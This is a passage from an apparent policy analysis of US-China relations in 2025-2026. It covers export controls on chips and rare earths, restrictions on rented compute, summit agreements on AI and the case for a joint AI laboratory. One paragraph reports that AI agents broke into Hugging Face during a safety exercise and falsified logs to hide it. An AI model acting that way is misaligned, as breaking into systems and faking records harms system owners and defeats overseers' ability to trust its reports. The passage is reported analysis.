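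This reply is reasonable as long as joint work doesn't also make cheating more rewarding. But a state that has learned the laboratory's methods might gain much more from a secret project. In this example, if the gain rose above about 83, the joint project would need better detection than the limit would.

The governments could also share many benefits without developing frontier models together. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep using existing AI and would offer access to AI infrastructure to encourage others to join. Belfield would let countries import advanced chips only if they accepted inspection. Joint development would also give each government a share in more capable models, which it might value enough to stop racing to build them alone. But if those models could cause human extinction, as Scher and colleagues fear, both countries would still be in danger even if they shared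 the models fairly.

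## What the United States and China did in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have not tried to build AI together, but they depend on each other for some supplies. Chinese companies want American chips, and American manufacturers need Chinese minerals. Since 2025 the two governments have repeatedly threatened to cut off these supplies. This trade ties the countries together less closely than a joint laboratory would, but it shows how each government treats a rival that relies on it.

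### Chips and rare earths

The United States controls exports of the best AI chips, and China has similar power over rare earths, metals used to make strong magnets for motors and missiles. China mines about 70% of the world's supply and refines about 90%. It also dominates the production of gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Expands controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
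| April 2025 | Raises tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% and restricts Nvidia's H20 chip | Raises tariffs on American goods to 125% and requires licences to export seven rare earths |
| May–July 2025 | Stops sales of chip-design software, then allows them again | Agrees to issue rare-earth licences faster |
| September–October 2025 | Extends export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Extends its rare-earth controls to some goods made abroad |
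| November 2025 | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries for a year | Suspends the new rare-earth controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad | Threatens countermeasures, but extends its suspension of the mineral ban |

The two governments agreed in Geneva in May 2025 to cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days, but within weeks each was restricting the other's supplies. Magnets stayed scarce, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had too few. The United States accused China of delaying export licences and stopped sales of the chip-design software that Chinese engineers need to develop advanced chips. It lifted that restriction in July, after more talks.

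In autumn 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and President Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce.

China kept the means to cut supplies of rare earths and other critical minerals again, although The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says it promised to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on them. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and that China still bans exports to American military users.

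Trade disputes continued during the truce. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reported that in June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

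China's Commerce Ministry said the new rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China could have done so by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November, but it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, about two weeks after the trade truce is due to end. The day after China made this extension, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

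### Did dependence restrain them?

The two countries' dependence on each other did not prevent the dispute, and it gave them most of the means they used to hurt each other. Both governments could do so much damage so quickly because American cars contained Chinese magnets and Chinese chip companies used American software.

It probably helped limit the damage. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. The bargain lasted about a year. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China now wants to stop export controls from escalating, and that restoring its rare-earth controls would wreck the truce (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

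China's restraint in November has other possible explanations. Xi expected to see Trump again in Miami in December and may have hoped to get the chip rule softened. China may also just be waiting, since a two-month extension lets it keep the threat while giving up very little.

The two governments also disagreed about whether either had broken the bargain. According to Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, the United States presented its rule as closing loopholes, and much depended on whether China accepted that explanation. A joint project would need a better way to settle such disputes, because each partner would keep passing laws about chips, data and secrecy that affected the project without mentioning it.

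Both countries are trying to depend less on each other. On 17 November Trump said the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months. This is probably too optimistic, because refineries usually take years to build. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority is to stop relying on the United States within two to three years. If either country succeeds, the other will have less to threaten it with.

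Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Supporters of such sales hoped they would keep Chinese developers attached to American technology. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview reported by The Straits Times that by November 2026 there was a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. China is apparently willing to use worse chips for a while to avoid depending on a supplier that might cut it off.

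American support for the trade also proved fragile. Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 amid allegations that a Chinese businesswoman close to him was a spy. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless. The new restrictions followed within days, though officials had been arguing about them for much longer. A joint laboratory would involve thousands of personal relationships between Americans and Chinese, and a single scandal could do it similar harm.

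### Cutting off rented compute

The November rule affects proposals to put shared chips in a third country because it requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

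A foreign data centre cannot avoid the rule by buying chips first and finding Chinese customers later. Chips installed years ago can also need new permission if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by paying someone else to do the training.

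A shared centre with 100,000 H100s, half of them for Chinese use, would exceed the limit more than 60 times over. The United States could license it, and presumably would if it had agreed to the project, but China would then depend on a licence that a later administration could withdraw. Trump has also said he will not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That would rule out Plan A's proposal to put American data centres in Mongolia.

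The rule also shows how quickly access can disappear. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies had made plans on that basis. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

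If China lost a full third of its compute, the rest would have to grow by half to make up for it. That would take about seven months at the 93% annual growth rate used earlier for Plan A, or 14 months at 40%. The actual loss will depend on enforcement. Like the loss of a shared cluster, it would be a serious setback, but China could recover. Recovery would be slower if China lost both the rented chips and its supply of new ones.

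Chinese companies are still allowed to rent chips inside the United States. The American government has therefore restricted Chinese use of American chips where it has the least control over them, but allows that use where it can more easily monitor the chips and switch them off. Critics of shared compute would expect the stronger partner to act in roughly this way.

Access to models can disappear faster than access to chips, because the developer only has to close an account. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based. Foreign nationals reportedly lost access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models in June 2026. A restriction based on nationality could affect researchers from allied countries as well as Chinese ones, and in a joint laboratory it could cut half the staff off from their own work.

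In a joint project, the partner that controlled the servers could likewise cut off access for reasons unrelated to cheating. A government that expected this would either demand a copy of the weights or keep building its own models.

### Three summits

Talks on AI continued while the two governments fought over chips. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology.

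The two countries also set up a Board of Trade, which is meant to agree on tariff cuts for $30 billion of "non-sensitive" goods in each direction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the word "non-sensitive" excludes chips, AI and export controls from the board's talks. If so, economic cooperation has been easiest in the areas least related to a joint AI project.

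In September China's Commerce Ministry said that officials had held a first dialogue on AI as part of the trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Attaching the dialogue to the trade talks gives officials a regular occasion to meet, but may also expose the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips.

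During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two sides agreed to hold further talks and to set up the channel for AI incidents. Their accounts are very similar, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the purpose of the talks as exchanging views on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

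In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, and described American economic policy in the same speech as an attempt "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). Reducing dependence would leave room for talks on safety, but it is hard to reconcile with an AI project that deliberately makes the two countries depend on each other.

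At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Voice of America reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

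*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A lot would depend on what "involved" means, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a computer is involved but has little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Voice of America that commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

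In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the agreement. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions but is less firmly recorded. It would also be very difficult to verify, since an inspector would have to see how a rival's armed forces make decisions during a war.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails in case they made the United States lose its lead. He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them.

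### Exchanging warnings and building together

Everything the two governments have announced involves exchanging information or setting rules for their own systems. The incident channel is the most concrete part, but it still needs a lot of work.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Voice of America that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in either country.

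One country could realistically mistake another's AI accident for an attack. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If agents like these had entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might have suspected a deliberate attack. A quick American warning could have helped, but only if China believed it, and a government that had ordered such an attack might send the same warning.

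Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and says both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons. An accident is much easier to report than an attack, but a report could still reveal how capable a new model is or which of a country's systems are easy to break into. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

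Such a channel could build some confidence and would require very little of either government. It would do almost nothing to deter cheating, because a government that misused it would lose only future warnings. It also wouldn't stop either country from racing to develop AI. For supporters of joint development, it would be useful mainly as practice, since two governments that can't agree on when to report an accident are unlikely to manage a laboratory together.

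### Science without frontier technology

Scientific cooperation has also moved away from joint AI work. The United States and China signed their first science and technology agreement, which covered a wide range of subjects, in 1979. When they renewed it for five years in December 2024, they limited it to basic research between government agencies. The American government said the new version excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, and added protections for researchers and rules on sharing data.

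A government-run AI laboratory would therefore need a separate agreement. The renewal still shows that two rivals can keep a useful arrangement by removing the parts that worry them most. It is less encouraging for joint AI development, because AI was one of the parts that worried the Americans.

Scientists working outside government programmes have cooperated more freely. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. The two countries produced about two and a half times as many joint papers as the next most productive pair, Britain and China. But the number grew by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021, the slowest annual growth since 2010. Politics may not be the only cause of the slowdown, since the pandemic made visas and travel harder to get.

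These papers are good evidence that American and Chinese researchers can work together, but much weaker evidence that they could do so in a frontier laboratory. The researchers mostly choose work they are free to publish, while frontier developers now keep many of their most useful methods secret.

### What the two sides want

Trump objects to joint development mainly because he thinks the United States is ahead and wants it to stay ahead. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said on 20 November, as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent argues that an American lead is also the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, the United States would give up both a military advantage and protection against cyberattacks if it shared a laboratory with China.

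This position is reasonable if the lead is large and likely to last. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations believes that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit are near the limit of what the relationship currently allows.

Chinese officials speak more warmly about cooperation. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and called for countries to share AI's benefits more widely. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States on AI "remain promising". China would gain more than the United States from most forms of sharing, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that it would keep an agreement. It has not offered to share control of its data centres or mineral supplies.

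Some Chinese academics are more sceptical. Cui Fan, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the Shenzhen meeting would not change America's decision to compete, and warned against "excessive illusions" about summits. Their assessments are quite close to Bessent's description of American policy.

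Several American analysts therefore recommend starting with exchanges that require little trust. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim is for each country to explain what risks it sees and what it can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but said even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. This approach seems sensible, though it offers no obvious way to move from discussing risks to sharing the technology that creates them.

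Politics in Washington may soon make even the talks harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and China's suspension of its mineral ban ends on 27 January. Both governments will have to decide again by then whether to keep supplying each other.
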